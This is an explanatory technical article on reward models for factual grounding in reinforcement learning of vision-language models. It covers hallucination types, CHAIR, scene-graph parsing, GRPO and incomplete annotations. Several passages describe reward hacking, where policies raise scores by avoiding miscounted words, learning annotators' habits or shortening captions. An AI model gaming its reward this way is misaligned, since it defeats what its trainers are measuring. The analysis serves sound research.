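# Reward models for factual grounding in reinforcement learning of vision-language models

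## Vision-language models, false descriptions and training by reward

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues explain in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) that such a model usually has three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connecting module converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the text. In the small open model that the company StepFun presents in its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the encoder has 1.8 billion parameters and the language model about 8 billion.

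The language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the image and the text so far. The text alone strongly influences the choice. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", the word "fork" is likely whether or not the image contains one. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) records this error, in which a caption mentions a fork that is not in the image. The paper compares the errors of captioning models with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. The captioning models that invented more objects tended to make the errors that the words-only model would have made.

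Grounding is the degree to which the image supports the claims in a description. A description can be fluent, plausible and badly grounded.

### Object, attribute and relation hallucinations

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. The other common errors are false descriptions of objects that are in the image. *GLSim* (2025) gives the examples of calling a blue car "a red car", which is an attribute hallucination, and describing a cat under a table as "sitting on a table", which is a relation hallucination.

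Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, define the types of hallucination more exactly. An attribute belongs to a single object, and it can be a colour, a position in the picture or an action that needs no second object, as in "sleeping woman". A relation joins two objects, as in "mirror above the sink". They also include scene hallucinations, such as a wrong "sunny" or "office". When the object itself does not exist, they count only the object word as an error, so a red car described in a picture without cars is one object hallucination and not also a wrong colour. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), by contrast, classifies wrong counts and wrong locations under objects, and groups relations with events and settings at the scene level. Error counts by type are therefore comparable between two studies only if both used the same scheme.

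How often a model hallucinates depends a good deal on how much it writes. When Nguyen and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for a short caption, 2.4% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image according to CHAIR, a measure that checks mentioned objects against the image's annotation. The figure was 27.0% when they asked for a detailed description. For mPLUG-Owl, it was already about 23% with short captions and only a little higher with detailed descriptions.

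### Why imitation does not penalise a false claim directly

The standard way to teach a model to describe images is supervised fine-tuning: show it an image with a reference caption and raise the probability of each word of that caption. For an image $V$ and a caption of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid V, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for the next token. The sum runs over the words of the reference and nothing else. During this training the model never writes a description of its own, so a dog that it would have added to the picture costs it nothing. There is some indirect pressure, since raising the probability of "horse" at one position lowers that of every other word there. But the pressure falls on "mare", which may be perfectly correct, as well as on "dog". Every token also carries the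 same weight, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, so a wrong article and a wrong object count alike.

Even accurate captions can teach a model to invent details. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on detailed human-written captions, and human raters rejected 33.4% of the statements in its descriptions. When the researchers repeated the training after editing out details that the model could not reliably answer questions about, the raters rejected 17.1%. In their explanation, a model that has to reproduce details it cannot make out learns to guess them. The raters judged only 20 images per model, and the share of the reference's details that the descriptions covered also fell, from 48.1% to 31.8%. *MVRCap* (2026) reports a similar problem in video, where a fine-tuned model picked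 up the elaborate style of its training captions without the grounding.

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes a whole description, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Rohrbach and colleagues examined captioning models trained this way on CIDEr, a score for similarity to reference captions. In one model, TopDown, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while CIDEr improved. In a simpler model without attention to image regions, the share fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.4%. They think the likely cause of the increase is that CIDEr penalizes invented objects too little. In one of their examples, a caption that mentioned a non-existent bench scored 0.87, while a caption of the same picture without the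 bench scored 0.54.

### Scene graphs, overlap, precision and recall

A reward for grounding must measure something more definite than similar wording. Many such rewards use a scene graph, which represents a scene as objects (nodes), their attributes, and the relations between them (edges). Each relation is a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (woman, riding, horse). The scoring procedure checks a description against a reference, which can be an annotation, a detection list or a caption.

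A photograph of a woman on horseback serves as the example throughout. Its reference lists five objects (woman, horse, helmet, fence and grass) and three relations (woman riding horse, woman wearing helmet, and horse on grass). The photograph also shows a saddle, which nobody annotated.

Some references give each object a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where it is. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree by dividing the area they share by the area they jointly cover. Two equal squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of 0.33. Chen and colleagues' strictest reward required an IoU above 0.5 for both objects of a triplet and an exact match of all three labels. Supervised fine-tuning cannot use such a measure. If the annotation has the coordinate 214 and the model writes 215, the loss counts the token as wrong, although the boxes coincide almost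 perfectly.

With $\hat{O}$ for the set of objects in the description and $O$ for the set in the reference, precision $P$, recall $R$ and their harmonic mean $F_1$ are

$$P = \frac{|\hat{O} \cap O|}{|\hat{O}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\hat{O} \cap O|}{|O|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision is the share of the description's content that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference's content that the description covers. Both can also be calculated for triplets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 give an F1 of 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

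On VG150, a standard scene-graph dataset, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model recalled 9.6% of the annotated triplets after supervised fine-tuning, and 23.8% after they added reinforcement learning with a recall reward. Part of the gain came from better formatting, since the share of unusable outputs fell from 39.5% to 0.08%.

### Learned reward models, rules and verifiers

The reward can come from several sources. A learned reward model is a neural network trained to score outputs using examples, typically comparisons between answers to the same question. A rule-based reward is computed by a fixed procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, describes one reward for correct final answers in mathematics and code that passes a compiler check, and another for the right format. A verifier is any rule or model that judges whether the evidence supports a claim. The one in *OmniVerifier-M1*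 (2026) takes an image and a prompt and returns a written judgement of whether they fit.

These categories overlap. A verifier may be a threshold on IoU or a large neural network, and its verdicts become a reward once a formula adds them up. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes a system that uses all of them: IoU or distance for tasks that require locating something, a 120-billion-parameter language model that checks answers to general visual questions, and a learned preference model for open-ended requests. The term "reward model" is also used loosely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, includes a "rule-based Reward Model" alongside a model-based one. In what follows, "reward model" covers learned models, rules and verifiers.

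The DeepSeek-R1 team kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Rule-based rewards are an attractive alternative, but they need something to check against. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that such rewards are only as useful as the verifiable ground truth behind them. An image has no single correct description, so grounding rewards split the description into small claims, each of which is true or false. The final formula may then be a simple fraction. However, a neural network often extracts the claims, and an object detector, if one supplies the reference, is also a neural network. A grounding reward that looks rule-based can therefore still have the weaknesses of learned models.

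### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is a common way to train a model on such rewards. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and judges each output against that prediction. Instead of training a second network, GRPO compares several outputs for the same input. StepFun used PPO for vision-language models, as did Nguyen and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues used GRPO.

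A step starts with one image and one prompt. The current policy writes a group of $G$ descriptions, with some randomness so that they differ. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question; Chen and colleagues used 8, and found training steadier with 16. The reward procedure gives each description a score $r_i$. The advantage of a description is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

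$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four descriptions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 give the same four advantages. Each advantage depends only on how a score compares with the others in its group, so a tiny difference in reward can affect the model as much as a large one. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the group's rewards don't move the model in either direction.

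The update then makes descriptions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic form every token of a description receives the same advantage. Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

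where $\rho_i$ is the new probability of description $i$ divided by its probability at the moment of sampling. (DeepSeekMath computes the ratio token by token.) Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good description brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as probable as before, and a bad one brings none once its probability has dropped to 0.8 times the old value. This matters only when the same samples serve for several updates. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch, at which point the ratio is still 1.

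The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the word probabilities of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight, which is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. A reward that counts only objects does not measure grammar, so a captioning model could drift towards bare lists of objects, and Nguyen and colleagues include the penalty partly to prevent this. The penalty is optional. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out for mathematical problems, and Chen and colleagues got better scene graphs without it. Their model writes structured lists, with less prose for training to degrade, so the result may not carry over to captions.

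This procedure does not depend on where the scores come from. *VCap* (2026) trains a captioning model with GRPO but treats the choice of algorithm as separate from the design of the reward, so any method that learns from the model's own samples and takes one number per caption could be used instead.

### The score as a stand-in for grounding

The algorithm therefore also treats wrong scores as correct. *DeepSeekMath* says it is impossible to guarantee a reliable reward signal, and cites a dataset of mathematical solutions in which about 20% of the labels are wrong, even though trained annotators labelled them carefully. Image descriptions add further difficulties. Grounding is a relation between a text and an image, but the usual score compares words extracted from the text with a reference that a person or a detector made from the image. Information can be lost both in extracting the words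 and in making the reference. A single score can also rise while the descriptions get worse. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), rewards that graded the whole caption at once rose quickly while the captions became shorter and left out more facts.

Three captions of the photograph of the woman on horseback will show where such a score and the image part company.

- Caption A: "A rider in a helmet sits on a horse while a dog runs alongside."
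- Caption B: "A woman rides a horse."
- Caption C is a list: woman, horse, helmet, fence, grass, saddle, tree, dog, car and bench.

The photograph contains no tree, dog, car or bench. A person looking at it can see at once that it shows a saddle and no dog. A program that has only the list of five annotated objects finds neither "saddle" nor "dog" on it.

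## Splitting a description into objects, attributes and relations

A program has to find "dog" in caption A before it can establish that "dog" is missing from the list of annotated objects. This is nearly trivial for one short sentence but harder for a paragraph, and mistakes carry over into the reward. There are four common approaches: the vision-language model can write a graph directly, or a program can search the text for known words, parse the text into a graph, or have a language model break it into separate claims.

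### Output that is already a graph

*SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) trains a model to write scene graphs directly, as Chen and colleagues did. Instead of caption A, such a model would write a row for each object in the same photograph, with its label and box coordinates, and then the relations. If it made the same mistake, one row would contain the label "dog" and four coordinates.

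Nobody has to interpret prose here, but a program still has to read the output, and a missing column can make that impossible. A format reward pays the model for keeping to the required layout. In *SpatialThinker* (2025) it is one term of the reward, beside counting, correct answers and localisation. Makarov and colleagues also use a validity mask $m(\hat{G})$, which is 1 if the graph $\hat{G}$ fits the format and 0 if it does not:

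$$R = m(\hat{G})\,\big(R_{\text{base}} + R_{\text{bal}} - P_{\text{hall}}\big).$$

The base reward includes the format reward, the second term balances precision and recall for relations, and the last term penalises unsupported objects and relations. An unreadable graph scores zero regardless of its content. Without the format reward, the penalty could push a readable graph with many unsupported elements below zero, which is worse than an unreadable graph scores.

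If a model never gets the format right, the mask gives every output in a group a score of zero, and the model cannot learn from that group under GRPO. This is a good reason to fine-tune on annotated graphs first, as Makarov and colleagues do. Some outputs were still invalid after that stage.

The mask checks only the layout, so a well-formed row passes even if it describes a dog that is not in the image. If a model writes a graph and then a caption, a reward on the graph also leaves the caption unchecked.

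### Known words: CHAIR

The simplest way to find the objects in an ordinary caption is to match its words against a list. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, looks for the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and maps synonyms to categories, such as "player" to "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

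An object counts as present if it is among the image's labels or if the same procedure finds it in a caption that a person wrote for the image. The labels alone would not do: COCO has a category for dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. The measure has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all captions}\}|}.$$

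If the synonym list maps "rider" to person, caption A mentions a person, a horse and a dog. One of the three is absent from the image, so the caption's CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33, and it counts as hallucinated in CHAIR$_s$. The helmet affects neither score because COCO has no helmet category. In caption C, the invented dog, car and bench count as errors, but the invented tree does not because trees are not among COCO's 80 categories either.

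*OVFact* (2025) criticises this dependence on COCO. It also notes that a later metric, THRONE, replaces the string matching with a language model but still asks that model about a predefined list of objects. A caption that names no objects cannot score badly on CHAIR, and Nguyen and colleagues designed their reward with this loophole in mind.

### From a sentence to a graph: SPICE and FACTUAL

Matching a caption against a list of object words finds no attributes or relations. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gets these from the caption's grammar. A dependency parser first identifies the grammatical links between words. Three steps then simplify expressions of quantity, resolve pronouns and handle plurals, and nine rules turn the links into a graph. One rule turns the link between "young" and "girl" into an object, girl, with the attribute young. The caption "A young girl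 standing on top of a tennis court" contains six propositions: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it.

A parser of this kind should extract from caption A the objects rider, helmet, horse and dog; the relations (rider, in, helmet) and (rider, sit on, horse); and running as an attribute of the dog. "Alongside" is awkward because the reader has to infer what the dog is alongside.

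Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) point out in *FACTUAL* that parsers based on grammar can get the meaning wrong, for example by extracting a shirt from "without a shirt". They had annotators look at images and captions together and write cleaner graphs for 40,369 short captions, choosing from fixed lists of about 400 verbs and 100 prepositions. They then fine-tuned a small language model to produce such graphs from the text alone. Human judges rated its output 92% complete and 93% correct, against 49% and 57% for the SPICE parser. *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later computed a training reward from the FACTUAL parser's graphs.

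Longer sentences are harder to parse, and Caption A has fourteen words. When Li and colleagues excluded captions with more than ten words and several facts from the training data and then tested on them, the share of captions parsed perfectly fell from 80% to 42%.

### Claims in plain language

Instead of building a graph, a language model can split a caption into atomic claims, short statements that each assert one thing. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. Caption A might become "a rider wears a helmet", "the rider sits on a horse" and "a dog runs alongside the horse". This method needs no fixed vocabulary, and the language model can add "the horse" after "alongside", where the caption leaves it out.

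With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of claims, their precision reward is

$$R_{\text{prec}} = \frac{|\mathcal{A}^+|}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $\mathcal{A}^+$ contains the claims that pass two tests. A vision-language model must confirm the claim from the image, and the claim must concern something a person could point to in the picture. Ye and colleagues added the second test to discourage commentary of little use.

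Precision depends on how finely the language model splits the text. One of the three claims above is false, so the precision is 0.67. If the last claim is split into "there is a dog", "the dog is running" and "the dog is next to the horse", three of the five claims are false and the precision falls to 0.4. Both splits are valid, and a consistent rule for choosing between them would solve the problem, but a language model may not split two similar captions the same way.

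In *ClaimDiff-RL*, a judge model compares the caption with a reference caption, lists only the differences, and then checks them against the image. For caption A, these differences might be the extra dog and the missing fence and grass. Claims on which the two captions agree are not counted, so how they would have been split matters less.

### Where extraction goes wrong

A word list cannot handle negation. When a caption correctly says "There is no dog", CHAIR still counts a hallucinated dog. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, found that the official script also regularly mistakes the colour orange for the fruit and reduces "seated" and "tied" to the nouns "seat" and "tie". *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds the case of text in the picture, such as a shirt with the word "cat" on it.

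How much these miscounts matter depends on the model. On 500 COCO images, Wang and Lai attributed 127 of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted for Qwen3-VL-8B to their three kinds of miscount, compared with only 9 of 431 for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen's captions were about 3.4 times as long, which does not fully explain a fourteenfold difference, so the way a model writes must also matter. Qwen invents about a quarter fewer objects than LLaVA once the miscounts are removed, although their official CHAIR counts are nearly equal.

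Every method has trouble with counts. If a picture shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR finds "person" in both and reports no error. SPICE keeps one node per kind of object and stores the number as an attribute. A wrong number then counts as only one error, but SPICE also merges a brown horse and a white horse into one horse that is both colors. Sometimes the text is ambiguous. From "three men reading books", SPICE makes one group of men reading books, while the parser it was based on makes several men with a book each. Li and colleagues note that both could be wrong, since three men might share two books. Their annotators could look at the image to check, which a text parser can't do.

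Other problems appear only in descriptions of several sentences. For example, a woman mentioned in the first sentence may be "she" in the second and "the rider" in the third. The usual workaround is to parse each sentence separately and merge nodes with the same name. This leaves "woman" and "rider" as two objects even though they are the same person, and it also merges two different women into one object.

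In *DiscoSG*, Lin, Teng and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works. Their dataset contains 400 descriptions with graphs written by expert annotators and 8,430 with graphs generated by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The expert-annotated descriptions average 181 words, while those in the FACTUAL data average 6. The researchers compared each parser's triplets (including attributes) with the experts' on 100 test descriptions. They also had GPT-4o check each graph for certain types of error, and had human annotators do the same for a smaller sample.

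| Parser | F1 of triplets (%) | Graphs with coreference errors (%), by GPT-4o / humans | Graphs with errors in relations across sentences (%), by GPT-4o / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTUAL, sentence by sentence | 49.4 | 61 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 53.2 | 36 / 80 | 81 / 80 |
| DiscoSG-Refiner-large | 66.2 | 43 / 30 | 85 / 100 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 28 / 80 | 86 / 100 |

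Coreference errors are failures to link "a woman" with a later "she". Lin and colleagues conclude that these are the easiest of the problems and that GPT-4o is a reliable stand-in for human annotators. The human figures hardly support either conclusion. In graphs produced by the fine-tuned GPT-4o parser, GPT-4o found coreference errors in 28% and the human annotators in 80%. However, the human percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten graphs per parser. Even the best parser seems to make at least one serious mistake on almost every long description. It also takes 37 seconds per description, against 0.2 seconds for FACTUAL, which is slow when every training step requires scoring many captions. DiscoSG-Refiner is a compromise that takes 0.7 seconds. It starts from the FACTUAL graph and uses a second small model to delete and add triplets.

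About a third of the triplets in the merged FACTUAL graphs have to be removed. Many come from sentences that describe no object. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a description of a ferry pier ends with remarks about everyday life and a narrative, from which the parser extracts (image, capture, narrative) and (narrative, is, everyday). The graph also lists the same people twice, as "people" walking on the pier and as "individuals" carrying bags. Zhang and colleagues removed phrases about atmosphere from their reference captions, but the policy can still write them. Such phrases count against a caption under Ye and colleagues' test. By the same definition, a true statement that there is no dog also counts against it, because an absent dog can't be pointed to.

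Parsing also removes hedges, because a triplet has no place for a word like "possibly". A cautious caption that says "possibly a dog" and a confident one that says "a dog" produce the same node.

Parsers also omit information that a text implies without stating. If a cat is on a mat and the mat is under a window, Lin and colleagues' guidelines require the relation (cat, near, window). In GPT-4o's evaluation, about three quarters or more of every parser's graphs were marked as lacking implied information of this kind. Some of these omissions are less errors than disagreements about how much to infer. A rider on a horse probably has a saddle, but adding one to the graph would be the kind of guess that grounding rewards should discourage.

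### Good enough for evaluation, too weak for training

Parsing errors affect evaluation surprisingly little. Lin and colleagues collected 200 descriptions containing a hallucination and had annotators correct each with as few changes as possible. SPICE scored the corrected version higher in 86.5% of pairs, both with the merged FACTUAL graphs and with the much more accurate refined ones. This is probably because the two versions share nearly all their text, so the parser makes the same mistakes on both and they cancel out.

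Averaging scores over many images also helps. When Anderson and colleagues compared whole captioning systems, each over 1,000 images, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements. For single captions on another dataset, the rank correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.73 between human judges. The 0.88 and 0.45 are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large.

GRPO scores each caption separately, and the captions in a group differ in wording. Suppose four captions of the rider all name the woman and the horse and say nothing false, but one adds that there is no dog. If the reward is precision computed with CHAIR's word list, "dog" counts as an error, so that caption scores 0.67 and the other three score 1. Its advantage is −1.73, and the others get 0.58 each. The advantages would be the same if the miscount lowered the score by only 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation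 of the group's rewards.

A parser misreads the same phrase the same way every time, so its errors push the policy in a consistent direction, whereas random errors would mostly add noise and slow training. A policy trained on CHAIR can raise its reward by avoiding the words "seated" and "orange", and it is not penalized for mentioning trees that aren't there. One trained on merged sentence graphs may gain by calling the same woman by three names, if the reference accepts all three. Anderson and colleagues warned in 2016 that ungrammatical captions could score well on SPICE.

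The problem also grows as the model improves. Wang and Lai's method, which blocks doubtful objects while the model writes, without reinforcement learning, reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's official count of hallucinations from 440 to 137, but 123 of those 137 were miscounts. If a policy reached this point by training on CHAIR, about nine tenths of its penalties from then on would be for its choice of words, and one tenth for objects that are not in the image.

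## Annotations, detectors and captions as the reference

After a parser extracts "saddle" from caption C, a program has to check the word against a reference. Every reference, whether people, a detector or another model made it, omits part of what is visible, and these omissions carry over into the reward.

### Scene graphs made by people

*Visual Genome* (2016) presents a dataset of about 108,000 photographs, annotated by more than 33,000 crowd workers. When workers wrote graphs of a picture's objects, attributes and relations directly, they recorded easy relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, instead of the important parts of the picture. The researchers therefore asked for descriptions of regions, about five words each, and had other workers extract the objects, attributes and relations from them. Software rejected any description too similar to an earlier one for the same image or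 to one of the 100 most common in the dataset. This made the graphs varied, but an object such as a saddle appears in a graph only if a worker chose to write about it. Three workers then voted on whether each attribute and relation was correct, which removed false entries but could not reveal missing ones.

The workers could use any words, and they produced 33,877 object names and 40,480 relation names. The widely used subset VG150 keeps only the 150 most frequent objects and the 50 most frequent predicates. *Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (Yang, Ang and colleagues, 2022) reports that this lowers the average number of relations per image from 21.4 to 5.7. The remaining labels still overlap. *TextPSG* (2023) points out that the list treats "man", "men", "woman" and "person" as separate objects, and "wears" and "wearing" as separate predicates. If a reward requires exact labels, a model that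 writes "person" where the annotator wrote "woman" gets no credit.

Yang and colleagues built the Panoptic Scene Graph dataset (PSG) to correct such faults. It covers 48,749 images that are in both COCO and Visual Genome, and it marks objects by pixel instead of by box. It adds 53 kinds of background, such as trees and pavement, to COCO's 80 object categories, so it could reveal that the tree in caption C is invented. Its 56 predicates overlap as little as possible. Two annotators worked on each training image and a third person checked the result.

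PSG still has only 5.7 relations per image. An average image has about 11 objects, which form 110 ordered pairs, so the annotators described roughly one pair in twenty. A caption could truthfully mention some of the other pairs, though many are too far apart to be worth describing. Annotators also rarely gave a pair a second predicate, although a person can hold a bottle and drink from it at the same time. According to *A Fair Ranking and New Model for Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (2024), only about 3% of the relation annotations have several predicates for one pair.

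### What an incomplete reference teaches

Caption C names ten objects. Six are in the photograph, but the annotators listed only five of them, so the caption's precision is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The unlisted object, a saddle, lowers the score as much as the dog, which isn't in the photograph.

One error of this size would hardly matter, but annotators omit the same kinds of things in thousands of images. Suppose they list every horse but only one saddle in five. A model that clearly sees a saddle has a 20% chance of getting credit for mentioning it. If the same model is only half sure that a distant shape is a horse, it has a 50% chance of getting credit for "horse", so a precision reward favours the guess over the observation. In general, if $p$ is the probability that an object is there and $c$ is the probability that annotators list it when it is, the chance of credit is $p \times c$. Only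 $p$ has to do with grounding, but a policy can also raise its reward by learning $c$ and mentioning the things annotators usually list.

A reward based only on recall penalises neither the saddle nor the dog. To penalise only the dog, the reward needs a reference that distinguishes "absent" from "not annotated". *Haystack* (2023) calls exhaustive scene graphs nearly impossible to make and adds negative annotations, which record that a particular relation does not hold. A reward could then penalise claims known to be false and ignore unchecked ones. However, the dataset was designed for testing rare predicates and is too small for training.

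Missing labels may matter less for comparing finished models than for training them. *CONCOR* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a trained model chooses its words. When its researchers deleted some of COCO's labels, either at random or starting with small objects, and rebuilt the test, the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But those methods had not been trained on the incomplete labels, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning has many thousands of chances to adapt to them.

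### The pull of "on" and "has"

The most common relation in Visual Genome is "on", partly because the word covers both position and attachment. It can be true of the same pair as a more specific predicate, as when a person is both "on" and "riding" a horse. Suppose annotators write "on" for six such pairs in ten and "riding" for the other four. If the reward counts only exact matches, the policy does best by always writing "on", which is true but less informative than "riding". Yang and colleagues did not allow their annotators to use "on" or "in" where a more precise predicate, such as "parked on", would fit.

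Chen and colleagues show one reference graph in which "has" dominates, and they consider their trained model's graph for the same image richer. Their recall reward gave no credit for the additional relations. They also report mean recall, which averages the recall for each predicate so that rare predicates count as much as common ones. On VG150, their 7-billion-parameter model had a recall of 23.8% but a mean recall of 11.4%. On PSG, the figures were closer, at 43.5% and 33.7%. The stricter rule for predicates may be one reason, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

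Their tests across datasets suggest how much of what a model learns comes from annotators' habits. PSG's photographs all come from Visual Genome, and the prompts listed the allowed categories, so the main difference between the two datasets is what people labelled and how.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Recall on VG150 (%) | Recall on PSG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on VG150 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
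| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on PSG | 4.4 | 43.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only, on VG150 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, on PSG | 8.9 | 37.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to supervised fine-tuning, and the models trained without it do transfer better. But the model trained only on the PSG reward still found less than half as many VG150 relations as the one trained only on the VG150 reward, so models must pick up some of the habits from the reward as well.

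### Object labels and detectors

COCO's labels cover only 80 categories, which makes it easier to look for every one of them, but some errors remain. *RePOPE* (2025) relabels the images in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, and reports more mistakes where COCO's labels implied "yes" than where they implied "no". In a reward, a wrong "yes" rewards the policy for naming something that isn't there. Boxes can also be missing. In a crowd, COCO's annotators needed to box only a few people and could mark the rest as one crowd region. *TIDE* (2020) reports that they often forgot the mark, so a detector that correctly finds the other people appears to be wrong. A reward that checks boxes or counts would treat correct answers as wrong in the same way.

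When a caption mentions something outside the 80 categories, a program can either ignore the word or count it as an error. CHAIR ignores it, so it penalises neither the saddle in caption C nor the invented tree. A reward with an open vocabulary would penalise the tree, but also the saddle unless someone had annotated it.

Most images have no labels, but a detector can easily supply them. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. They trained InstructBLIP with a reward that balances the precision and recall of the objects in a caption. In one run, the list of true objects came from COCO's annotations. In two others, it came from the detectors YOLOv8x and YOLOv11x, and the team kept only detections with confidence above 0.7.

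| Source of the object list in the reward | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated (%) | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 59.1 |
| YOLOv8x | 7.8 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| COCO annotations | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Training with YOLOv11x achieved about nine tenths of the reduction achieved with human labels. This is encouraging, but the conditions favored the detectors, because both were trained on COCO and CHAIR checked the captions against COCO's labels. Photographs of a different kind would probably produce more missed and false detections. If the detector misses a horse, the reward treats a correct "horse" as a hallucination, and if it mistakes a bush for a dog, the reward treats a hallucinated "dog" as correct. Raising the detector's confidence threshold reduces false detections but increases missed ones.

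Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a more accurate detector reduces hallucination further, but their evidence is weak. YOLOv11x is only slightly more accurate than YOLOv8x, the share of hallucinated objects is the same for models trained with either detector, and each figure comes from a single training run. They also don't report how many of the true objects the detector-trained models still mentioned, so some of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects.

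Both detectors recognise only COCO's 80 categories, so neither the reward nor the test checked objects such as helmets, saddles or trees. Nguyen and colleagues recommend open-vocabulary detectors for practical use. In their Visual Genome experiments, they instead combined the annotated objects with those mentioned in the written descriptions. With this longer list, the reward wrongly penalises fewer objects that are in the image, but any false entry in either source also enters the reward.

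### Captions corrected by experts

A detailed caption can serve as a reference for objects, attributes and relations, and it needs no fixed vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues made a dataset of such captions, RefinedCaps, to train SC-Captioner, a model that is rewarded for good changes when it revises its own captions. They took 6,500 random images from COCO's training set and had GPT-4o draft the captions. Human experts then corrected anything false or ambiguous, including counts and positions, and added missing objects and important relations. Each caption had to include at least 80% of the objects in the image and at least one attribute for each main object in the foreground.

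In one example, two people in umbrella hats stand in a kitchen. The draft caption described one person's arm as over the other's shoulder and mentioned a single bowl. The experts changed the shoulder to the waist and the single bowl to two upturned bowls, and added a kettle, a microwave and a table with a flower pot. The finished captions average 121 words and 16.8 objects.

The 80% rule still allows many omissions. If a caption mentions 16.8 objects and covers exactly 80% of those in the image, it omits about four. The percentage also depends on what counts as an object. An annotator who treats a saddle as part of the horse can reach 100% without mentioning the saddle.

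Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward sometimes penalizes the model for adding a true detail that the reference lacks. They argue that this is uncommon when the reference is fairly complete, and that it does little harm. They base this on their own observation, and their experiments test it only indirectly. When they removed the penalty for mistakes, object precision fell from 80.2% to 77.5% and recall rose only slightly, from 66.0% to 67.6%, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the penalized additions were true. The method also worked when they trained on DOCCI, a public dataset whose captions average 13.3 objects. But DOCCI also differs from RefinedCaps in its images and writing style, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of completeness. A direct test would be to delete a growing share of the objects from RefinedCaps and train a model on each version.

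For evaluation, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o list objects in each test image beyond those in the reference captions, had people check the additions, and accepted these objects too when calculating precision. Otherwise, a correct object missing from the reference would count as an error. They consider this same problem minor in the reward.

### Graphs written by models

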